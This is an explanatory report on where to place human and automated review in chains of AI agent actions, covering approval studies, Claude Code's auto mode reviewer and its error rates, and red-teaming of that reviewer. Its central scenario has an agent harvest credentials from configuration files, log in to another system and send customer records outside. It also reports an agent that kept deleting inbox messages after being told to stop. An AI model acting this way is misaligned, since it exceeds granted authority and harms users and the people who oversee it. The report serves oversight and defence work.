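# Review points for chained AI agent actions: detecting changes in pace, scope and intent

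## How a chain of agent actions works and where a review can sit

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, query databases, edit files and send messages on a user's behalf. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process records, and one request can set off hundreds of actions without human involvement. Ordinary access controls check whether an account may perform a given action, but not whether a long series of permitted actions still serves the original request, so an agent can start with a modest query and end up doing something nobody authorised.

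A review point is any place in a chain of actions where a person or a program checks what the agent is doing. People who build and regulate agents disagree about where to put them. Some want a person or an automated reviewer to approve each action. Others prefer a monitor that judges the whole sequence, or limits set before the agent starts.

### The agent loop

Agents of this kind run in a short cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The software around the model sends it a prompt containing the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, meaning a single command, query or message. If it requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call, and Bolin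 notes that hundreds of calls could come first. The whole sequence of actions on a task is the agent's trajectory.

The model only proposes tool calls, and a separate program decides whether and how to run them, according to *How it works*, the documentation for Qoder, another coding agent. A check can hold an action between proposal and execution. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes hooks for this purpose, small pieces of code that intercept, modify or block a call before it runs. Blocking a call doesn't end the run, because the model receives a rejection message as the tool's result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed.

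The prompt grows with every result, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the prompt passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, so a reviewer who wants the complete record needs a log kept outside the prompt.

An agent can also hand part of its task to a subagent, which works with its own prompt and context and usually has fewer tools. The subagent's final output returns to the parent agent as a tool result. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why this makes review harder. Inside the subagent, the parent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so every delegated task looks fully authorised. A reviewer who reads only the subagent's record can't tell whether the user asked for the task.

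Permissions set in several places determine what a call can reach. In Anthropic's developer kit, a developer can approve some tools in advance, forbid others, and cap the number of cycles or the money spent. Both caps are off by default. Codex confines its built-in command tool to a sandbox, a closed-off environment, but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. The systems that the agent contacts also check a credential (a password, key or token that proves identity) and allow whatever that credential's account is permitted to do.

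The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, recommends that each agent have its own identity and only the access its task needs, and that users delegate no more authority than they hold. IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). An agent can get around these access limits by using a credential it finds during its task, because the receiving system registers a valid login and applies the limits of someone else's account. When the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with five partner agencies, it listed privilege escalation, which means gaining access beyond what one's own account allows, among the new risks of agents.

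### A request that turns into a leak

Suppose a support manager asks an agent to summarise last quarter's refund complaints. The agent then does the following:

1. It queries the ticket table.
2. It reads the attachments to the tickets.
3. It queries the full customer table.
4. It meets an access error and searches configuration files for credentials.
5. It logs in to a second system with a credential it found.
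6. It lists what is there.
7. It copies 200,000 records into an archive.
8. It sends the archive to an outside address.

Security staff would call step 5 lateral movement, which means going from one system to others inside a network, usually with credentials picked up on the way. Step 8 is exfiltration, which means moving data out to a place where it isn't allowed. The manager may still receive a good summary even when the agent has taken both steps.

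Most of these steps look like ordinary work when checked one at a time. The agent's account is allowed to read the customer table, so step 3 does not break an access rule. Engineers search configuration files every day, the login at step 5 uses a valid credential, and listing files is routine. *SafetyDrift* (2026), a study that tries to predict violations before they happen, describes a similar chain of growing data access followed by an outside message, and notes that a system checking each action independently would likely approve all of them. Step 8 is the most likely to be flagged on its own, since many companies would flag an archive being sent to an unknown address whatever came before it.

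The rules that software enforces differ from the limits of the task, which usually nobody has written down. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper, argues that whether an action is harmful depends on how the authority it uses compares with the authority the user granted. According to the paper, models overstep because their input doesn't include the authority they were granted.

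In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code pairs of prompts that were identical except that only one included a block of text stating what the user consented to. The agent took out-of-scope actions in 17.1% of runs without the block and 0.0% of runs with it. The researchers interpret this as agents matching the declared text instead of working out the boundary. The result therefore shows that a written scope helps on short coding tasks, but it is little evidence of how agents handle a boundary that nobody spelled out.

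*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines the task's boundary as $B = (D, T, S, H)$, where $D$ is the data the agent may access, $T$ the tools it may use, $S$ the objective it may pursue and $H$ the time over which it may persist. For a trajectory $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, an indicator $\varphi(a_i, B)$ equals 1 when action $a_i$ breaks the boundary and 0 otherwise. Drift occurs when $\sum_i \varphi(a_i, B) > 0$ and no attacker caused it. Under this definition, at least one action does break a limit, but no access rule encodes that limit.

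The test tasks also reproduce the way one step leads to the next. A legitimate call returns a realistic detail that makes an unauthorised follow-up look natural, much as a refund ticket contains a customer number that points to the customer table. The models that completed at least 90% of these tasks drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. Yet for 86.18% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without drifting, so the overreach was mostly avoidable. Because every task contains a deliberate temptation, these figures don't estimate how often agents drift in everyday use. Excessive data collection peaked between 20% and 50% of the way through a run, and expansion beyond the requested objective peaked between 60% and 80%, which is the same order as in the refund example.

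### Four reasons for leaving the task

The same eight steps can have different causes. One is overeager help, where the agent works towards the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. In a case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent met an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens, which is almost exactly step 4. Qu and colleagues define an overeager action narrowly, as one that the prompt doesn't authorise, explicitly or implicitly, and that either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location, so opening a harmless extra file doesn't count.

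An honest mistake is an error about the facts. For example, the agent might mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or another person's code branch for its own. In the refund case, it might log in to the second system because it assumes the records there are dummy data.

In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, a file or a tool's output. One of the attachments at step 2, for example, could contain an instruction to send customer records to a certain address. Prompt injection sometimes resembles overeager help, because the tempting details in the tasks of Cao and colleagues also arrive through tool results. They distinguish the two by whether the text contains an instruction.

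The remaining cause is deliberate misuse by the operator, the person running the agent. In this case, the manager is the thief and uses the refund complaints as a pretext. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on training automated reviewers, lists malicious user requests, prompt injection and flawed agent reasoning among the possible origins of an unsafe run. The fourth entry in Anthropic's list is instead a misaligned model that pursues its own goal. When the company introduced the feature, it said it had not seen this in practice.

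A reviewer who can block an action may not need to know what caused it, and Anthropic's response to all four causes on its list is to block the action. The cause matters more when choosing the standard for judging a run. Comparing the run with the user's request can expose overeager help, mistakes and injections, but not misuse, where the agent is doing what the user wanted. To catch misuse, the reviewer needs a limit set by the organisation.

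### Pace, scope and intent

When a chain of actions departs from the assigned task, the change can show in how much the agent does, what it acts on, and what the actions accomplish together.

| | Meaning | What software can log | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | How fast and how much the agent acts | Time of each call, calls per minute, records read, systems contacted | One quarter's tickets, later 200,000 records |
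| Scope | Which data, systems, credentials and destinations the agent touches, compared with what the task needs | Tables and files opened, account behind each call, machines contacted, outbound addresses | The ticket table, later a found credential, a second system and an outside address |
| Intent | What the sequence of actions is working toward, compared with what the user authorised | The request, the plan, any approvals, the calls in order with their contents | A summary, later a bulk export |

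Pace is the easiest to measure, but a log that stores only the text of a query doesn't show how many records came back. To measure scope, somebody has to write down what the task needed so that it can be compared with the log's record of what the agent touched.

A reviewer has to infer intent from the sequence of actions because no log field records it. The word "intent" here implies nothing about a mind. Under the instructions in *StepGuard*, a reviewing model determines, in order, what the run is based on, whether it serves a legitimate goal of the user, what concretely happens, and, if the run is unsafe, which action was the first or main unsafe one. None of these measures captures whether anyone can undo an action, which *SafetyDrift* tracks alongside data exposure and tool escalation.

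In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) propose a shared log format that covers the model called, the tools invoked and the data accessed. They think recording every reasoning step and interaction costs too much to be practical, and the data is often split among several companies that don't share it.

### Where a review can sit

The research firm Gartner, in a Japanese article published by ITmedia (2026), distinguishes four points for a human check: before an action, during the run, before anyone receives the output, and on a sample of finished work. IMDA also considers review of the agent's plan, which the reviewer may do better to edit than to approve or reject. An automated reviewer can work at any of these five points.

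A review of the plan can prevent harm most easily, because nothing has happened yet, but it covers only what the plan mentions. A sensible plan for the refund summary would list tickets and attachments, but would be unlikely to mention an access error that the agent hadn't yet encountered.

A review before an action works as a gate that holds the action until the reviewer allows it. This also prevents harm, including harm that no plan covered, but each stop takes time and attention. Gartner would reserve it for actions where an error would do more damage than the delay. IMDA suggests approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for atypical ones, such as access to a database outside the agent's work.

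During the run, the agent can pause and ask when something is uncertain, or a monitor can follow the log and interrupt. IMDA recommends alerts on events such as attempted unauthorised access or repeated failed tool calls. An interruption prevents only the steps that haven't run yet. The exposure window, which is the time from the first unauthorised action until the agent stops, can be long. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it. Software can also run several read-only calls at once, so a batch of reads may finish before anyone receives an alert about one of them.

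A review before release holds the finished output back from customers, records or other systems. Gartner adds the condition that the organisation must be able to hold the output back reliably. Such a review prevents harm from the output itself but comes too late to prevent harm from the agent's earlier actions. *SNARE* (2026), a study of coding agents, points out that any intermediate call can exceed the agent's authority while the task still passes as complete.

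*AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested agents when an attacker had planted risky content in the user's message, a file, a web page, a tool or the agent's memory. Of 6,560 runs, 66.22% were unsafe but still delivered the required work. Similarly, a reviewer could find the refund summary faultless and not see that the agent had sent the archive out through a tool call.

Reviewing a sample of finished runs can find harm but not prevent it. If a company checks one run in fifty at random, a run that leaks data has a 2% chance of being checked, and by then the data is gone. The company does learn how its agents behave over time, which it can use to set the other reviews.

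### Two kinds of error

Every reviewer makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless action that the review blocks or flags. For example, a reviewer might stop step 2 because an attachment contains a home address. A false negative is a dangerous action that the review lets through, such as the login at step 5 if the reviewer accepts it because the credential is valid. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the review blocks or flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through.

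Suppose steps 1 and 2 count as harmless and steps 3 to 8 as dangerous, and a reviewer judges all eight and objects to steps 2, 5 and 8. The false-positive rate is 1/2 and the false-negative rate is 4/6, or 67%. Even with these high error rates, if the reviewer works as a gate, the objection at step 5 keeps the agent out of the second system, and the later steps never happen unless the agent finds another way in. If the same reviewer judges the same steps a day later, the error rates are the same, but the archive has already reached the outside address.

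The rates also depend on who decides what counts as dangerous. Step 3 is excessive if the manager wants a list of common complaints, but the agent may need part of the customer table if she wants complaints broken down by region. Even with written definitions, people don't fully agree on such labels. When Qu and colleagues had 50 of their samples labelled again, Cohen's kappa was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A monitor of whole sequences is scored once for the eight-step run, so its error rates don't compare directly with those of a reviewer who judges each call.

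## The case for a person approving each action

A person who has to approve each action could stop the refund leak at any of its eight steps, using knowledge that isn't in any log. The support manager knows what kind of summary she wanted, so she can tell whether the agent needs the full customer table at step 3. She may also know that the second system belongs to the payments team, or that the company's lawyers asked everyone last week to stop copying customer data. A program can use these facts only if someone has written them down.

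A user approving an action knows whether she consented to it, while an automated reviewer has to infer her consent from a transcript. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automated reviewer for Claude Code had let through, it found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

Many software developers judge a permission request by whether it fits the task. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who work with agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. One interviewee asks the agent why something should be deleted and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it by hand. This kind of judgment doesn't require a list of forbidden actions,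 so a person can refuse an action that no rule covers.

Approval also makes someone answerable for the decision. In an opinion piece for The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that a bank may need to keep a human checkpoint for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. Pan adds that the bank should be able to explain which risk the checkpoint controls.

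Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated reviewer would replace most approval requests. It still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text, as of 27 July 2026, of the human oversight provision in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for anomalies, and interpret, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt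 the system with a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state.

Under the article, overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on what a system produces. With an agent, this bias would mean being ready to approve an action because the agent proposed it.

This text does not require a person to approve each action. A company could probably satisfy it with a trained supervisor, a live log and a stop button, if that arrangement suited the risk. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the Act does require at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A second approver would also help with deliberate misuse by an agent's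 operator, because a manager who wants to steal the customer records will approve every step herself.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products covered by Annex I. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, links the December date to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14. The article doesn't cover agents outside these two groups, and an agent that summarises refund complaints may well be outside both.

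Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a mismatch between the causes of automation bias and the way the Act divides responsibility between the provider, who builds the system, and the deployer, who uses it. With approval requests, for example, the provider can describe the bias in a manual, but that doesn't give the employee more time to review each request. The deployer decides how much time she has and how many agents she supervises.

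### Prompts, allow rules and plan approvals

In manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The prompt for a shell command shows the command and a short description, such as "Run the test suite". According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can approve the command once, approve it and stop further questions about similar commands, or refuse it. Some prompts also offer a switch to the automated reviewer. A refusal normally ends the agent's turn, but if the user adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason and carries on.

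The software enforces these stops, but nothing enforces an instruction telling the model to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

Even in manual mode, Claude Code doesn't ask the user to approve every action. It treats a built-in set of commands as read-only, including `cat`, which prints a file, and `grep`, which searches text, and normally runs them without a prompt. In the refund example, a similar agent could therefore search configuration files for credentials at step 4 without asking the manager for approval.

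Any call that matches an allow rule runs without a prompt. When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that also covers later sessions in the same project. Users can also write rules by hand, using an asterisk to stand for any text. The rule `git log *` lets the agent read a project's history, while `git *` lets it use every Git command, including those that discard or publish work. The rule `python *` is broader still, because a Python script can do almost anything the user's account can. Rules that forbid an action or require a prompt take priority over allow rules.

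Plan approval comes earlier than approval of a single action and covers more. In plan mode, the agent explores, reads files and writes a proposal, but normally can't edit the source files until the user approves. According to Anthropic, the user can edit the plan directly, approve it and review each later edit themselves, or approve it and leave the later checks to the automated reviewer. The remaining option, "No, keep planning", lets the user tell the agent what to change.

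*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner's survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, plus commercial agents, found that the commercial products tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests. The survey criticises the requests for the work they cause and the guardrails for their lack of transparency. A user who tires of the requests therefore has to accept the guardrails or switch the checks off.

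### One dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on how well people review these prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it called a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own code. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command caused no damage.

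Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The margin of error for the human figure is about two percentage points. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who met the command early in a session, compared with about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, the decline in a person's attention as requests accumulate, but fatigue accounts for little of the overall result. If the testers had kept up their early rate, they would have caught about 17% of the commands instead of 13.6%, and more than four in five would still have approved. The two rates also come from different people, because each tester saw only one swapped prompt. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose the moment of the swap or how many testers had passed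 50 prompts. Testers who reached high prompt counts may have clicked faster from the start.

Anthropic's usage data also supports this. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% the company reported in its earlier account of auto mode. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. If 5 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of all requests. A reviewer who refuses 3% at random could also reach 97%, while catching almost none of the dangerous ones. Telling careful reviewers from careless ones requires knowing which requests they should have refused, and the experiment provides that for only one command per person.

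The allow rules are harder to explain as careful review. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule for a whole programming language, such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent to allowing everything. If both percentages refer to all active users, as their sum suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows almost anything. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

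Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The 97% figure doesn't describe these sessions, where the user sees almost no prompts.

Developers describe their own habits similarly, though more favourably. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate because the data is self-reported. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a fast tool.

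### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers lacked the main advantage of a human reviewer. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had no colleagues' data to protect and little of the background that the support manager brings to the refund request. A strange command in a practice environment may also have looked like part of the exercise. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they took more care at work than on personal projects. Both habits suggest that the experiment understates how many dangerous commands developers would refuse on systems they care about. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more attentive than a tired developer would be.

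Anthropic also had a commercial reason to prefer one outcome, because it was testing a rival to its own product. It published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and it reports that organisations' auto mode users ship about 25% more code changes. A vendor recorded the answers, which gives some protection against bias. However, the announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, and it calls the participants "professional testers", while its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces, calls them "paid developers". Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that people stop paying attention to frequent requests for confirmation. He asks for independent verification of the company's separate claims about prompt injection.

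The announcement also leaves out how often the testers refused harmless commands. A skilled reviewer refuses dangerous commands more often than harmless ones, but the experiment measured only how often testers refused the dangerous ones. Someone who refused one prompt in seven without reading any of them would therefore score about as well as the average tester.

In Yan's experiment, which had no institutional sponsor, 34 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions and approved or refused each one. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went further than the tasks required, for example by reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The participants blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they could tell the two apart.

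Participants were best at refusing a public post saying that the user was travelling, which only 20.6% approved. A third approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet, and 88.2% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. The study counts that call as overreach, but many travellers would welcome it.

Several differences between the studies could explain the large gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. Seven of the 18 requests were out of bounds, a far higher share than a developer would normally meet, and the participants had just answered questions about which actions they would want an assistant to take. They made all 18 decisions in a little over two minutes on average, so they had little time to tire. No real money or data was at stake. Because the studies differ in so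 many ways, neither gives a general rate for human review. Yan's result shows that people can do much better than 13.6% when they understand what they are approving.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information for the user to decide. In one case, the agent asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only cases where something had already gone wrong, so they don't show how often prompts fail, but they do show that reading the prompt more closely wouldn't always have helped.

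Psychologists studied both weaknesses long before coding agents existed. In vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a moving pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that rarity itself also makes people miss targets. People searching images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

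Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a well-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. They gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid that flagged most of the events needing a response. When the aid missed an event, these participants responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for participants who watched the instruments without an aid. People answering a permission prompt face a similar temptation, because reading the agent's short description of a command is easier than reading the command itself.

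The decline in Anthropic's experiment fits the vigilance research, and the single dangerous command in a long session fits the research on rare targets. But the overall result is much worse than in either of the older studies that report percentages. Wolfe's participants found 70% of the rare targets, while Anthropic's testers caught 17% of the commands even when they were fresh. Unlike participants in the older experiments, the testers weren't told exactly what to look for. A company that wants to improve human review can tell its staff what a dangerous request looks like, but it can't do much about their attention span.

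### Asking rarely, and about the right things

People who support human approval can accept most of this evidence and still argue that the problem is only how companies use it. They would have the agent ask for approval rarely, for its plan and for irreversible steps. Pan recommends something similar for banks, where a suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new counterparty may need a person's judgement, but assembling documents within tight permissions may not.

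In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of developers said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. More than half said they would never give an agent full administrator rights.

The research on rare targets gives this position some support. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and software clears 95% of the harmless ones without clearing the dangerous one. The person then sees about 51 requests, one of them dangerous. If people review requests the way they search images, they should catch the dangerous one more often than if they reviewed all 1,000.

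A second group in Yan's experiment provides a limited check on that idea. A model had already cleared 8 of the 18 actions, so these 44 participants decided only the other 10, which included all seven overreaching ones. They blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no better than the 59.6% blocked by participants who decided all 18. But 18 prompts is already a small number, and seven of the actions were overreaching, too many for rarity to matter. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a developer went from 200 requests a day to 10.

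Users reject plans 13 times as often as individual actions. This is the best evidence from real use, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that users approve whatever appears on the screen. Plans are also more natural to review, because they are written in ordinary sentences that the user can compare with the request.

Still, most of those rejections may have nothing to do with danger. Users also choose "No, keep planning" to ask for a different approach, a smaller change or a missing step. If Anthropic counts those answers as rejections, its data does not distinguish a user who wants a better plan from one who spots an unauthorised database query. Plan mode probably also attracts people who already intend to supervise closely. The 39% therefore shows that people engage with plans, but not whether they would notice overreach in one. An experimenter could test this by planting an unauthorised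 step in a plan and counting the objections, much as Anthropic's vendor planted a command, but the announcement reports no such test.

The defenders have less evidence for steps that nobody can undo. Most testers approved the planted command even though it was clearly dangerous. The defenders' best answer is that it appeared in the same box, with the same choices, as dozens of harmless commands. At step 8 of the refund leak, a separate warning that the agent is about to send 200,000 customer records to an outside address would probably give the manager a better chance of stopping the leak than a line of code that uploads an archive. Yan's results are consistent with that, although the experiment didn't isolate the effect of wording. Salerno and colleagues recommend prompts that make clear whether the user can reverse an action, and a way to reject a whole approach instead of one step at a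 time.

Approving the plan wouldn't have covered the access error in the refund leak, and by the time the agent hit that error, the manager may already have handed later decisions to someone else. For example, the first option in Claude Code's plan prompt approves the plan and starts the work in auto mode, where a program decides, instead of the user, whether the agent may log in to a second system.

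## The case for an automated reviewer on each action

An automated reviewer is a program, usually a second language model, that allows or blocks an action before it runs. The argument for using one is that human reviewers tire, while a program can check the three-hundredth command as carefully as the first, even when nobody is at the keyboard. Its weakness is that it can judge an action only from the information in its input.

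Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode first checks what the agent reads. When a tool returns a web page, a file or other output, a separate scan looks for text meant to take over the agent. If the scan finds any, the software still passes the content to the agent, but adds a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to what the user asked.

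Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that when the agent proposes an action, any user rules that forbid it or require a prompt take effect before the automated reviewer. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists a few actions that no mode approves automatically, including commands that delete critical folders.

Many of the remaining actions skip the reviewer. File reads and text searches run immediately, as they do in manual mode, and so do actions that match a narrow allow rule. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as one covering every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, since Anthropic reasons that developers can check them later through version control. The reviewer checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and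 file operations outside the project.

The review has a fast stage and a slow one. In the fast stage, a model answers yes or no on whether to block the action, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If the answer is no, the action runs. If the answer is yes, the model reads the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second answer decides whether the action runs.

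The model is instructed to judge an action by what it would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model has to judge the script's contents. More than twenty rules describe what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and interfering with other people's work. In the refund example, the search for credentials at step 4 and the transfer to an outside address at step 8 match rules of this kind, but the query of the full customer table at step 3 probably doesn't.

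When the agent hands work to a subagent, the reviewer can refuse a task that the user never asked for. After the subagent finishes, the reviewer reads everything the subagent did, in case planted text took it over partway through. If the reviewer objects at that point, it only adds a warning to the results, which still reach the parent agent.

A single block doesn't stop the agent, but after three in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops it and asks the user to step in. If the agent is running without a user interface, the software ends the process.

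### What counts as consent

When an action matches a block rule, the reviewer still checks for an exception, such as installing a package that the project already lists, and then for the user's authorisation. Under its instructions, the reviewer treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" doesn't permit deleting a batch of code branches, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than permission.

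Vague requests don't count as consent because they leave the agent to choose the target or the method. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had agreed to cancel a job, but not necessarily that one, which could have belonged to a colleague. The drawback of this strictness is that a user who does want every old branch deleted has to say so.

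A clear instruction from the user makes the reviewer more likely to allow an action. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, includes a check in which the user's own message contained the instruction to make a tool call, and auto mode allowed every call. This is mostly the intended behaviour, since the user had asked for the calls, but it gives little protection against deliberate misuse. Anthropic has since added "hard denies", a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, even on request, which includes sending code or secrets outside. A manager stealing customer records could still switch out of auto mode and run the command herself, unless her company prevents that.

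### Error rates in March 2026

When Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026, it published error rates for the fast stage alone and for both stages together. The harmless actions used to measure these rates came from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. One set of dangerous actions came from real sessions in which the agent had been overeager, and the other consisted of generated attempts to leak data.

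| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slow stage raises the miss rate because it examines only actions the fast stage has flagged, and it can release those but not catch others. Of 10,000 harmless calls, the fast stage would stop 850 and the slow stage would release about 810 of them. The slow stage would also release roughly one in nine of the overeager actions the fast stage caught. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

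The 17% is the most relevant of these figures and also the least certain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those may be harder for a model to notice too.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer mistook a related approval for consent. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a set of code changes awaiting review), and the reviewer treats this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the existing history. Or the reviewer stretches the user's earlier approval of something similar to cover the new action. In the refund case, the manager might tell the agent to look up one customer's address, and the reviewer might accept this as permission to read the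 whole table. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

Clearer rules can help with a different part of the problem. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested models on 2,643 synthetic tool calls and 28 rules. When the rules came with examples of what they did and didn't cover, all 23 models available for the comparison caught more violations, and 21 also raised fewer false alarms. One model caught 98.2% of violations, up from 89.3%, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. These gains may not hold up in real use, since the calls were synthetic and Beno works for Agent Approve, a vendor in this field. Even if they do, examples only explain what a rule means, so a reviewer can't learn from them what a particular user agreed to earlier.

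### Evidence from August 2026

According to Anthropic, auto mode blocked 89% of the testers' dangerous commands, and this rate did not change with session length. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. It missed 116 commands in total, so a tester checking its decisions would have caught about one in twenty of its misses.

This experiment tests whether a reviewer recognises danger, which auto mode already did well in March. It is weaker evidence about consent, because the dangerous command replaced the text of an unrelated prompt. Willison also points out that 11% of the commands, which Anthropic itself called clearly dangerous, would still have got through.

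The August announcement gives no new false-positive rate, so it isn't clear whether auto mode now blocks more harmless work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about three customers, gives a rough indication. One of them, the software company Gusto, found at least one block in about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May. A Gusto engineer thought the blocks he had seen made sense, but nobody reports how many of the others were correct.

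*Red-teaming auto mode* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a pilot in which the British AI safety company inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones auto mode would miss. Anthropic received some of the successful attacks and strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then retested the reviewer on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic could study, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the held-out attacks are stronger evidence, because they show that the changes did more than fix the examples Anthropic had received.

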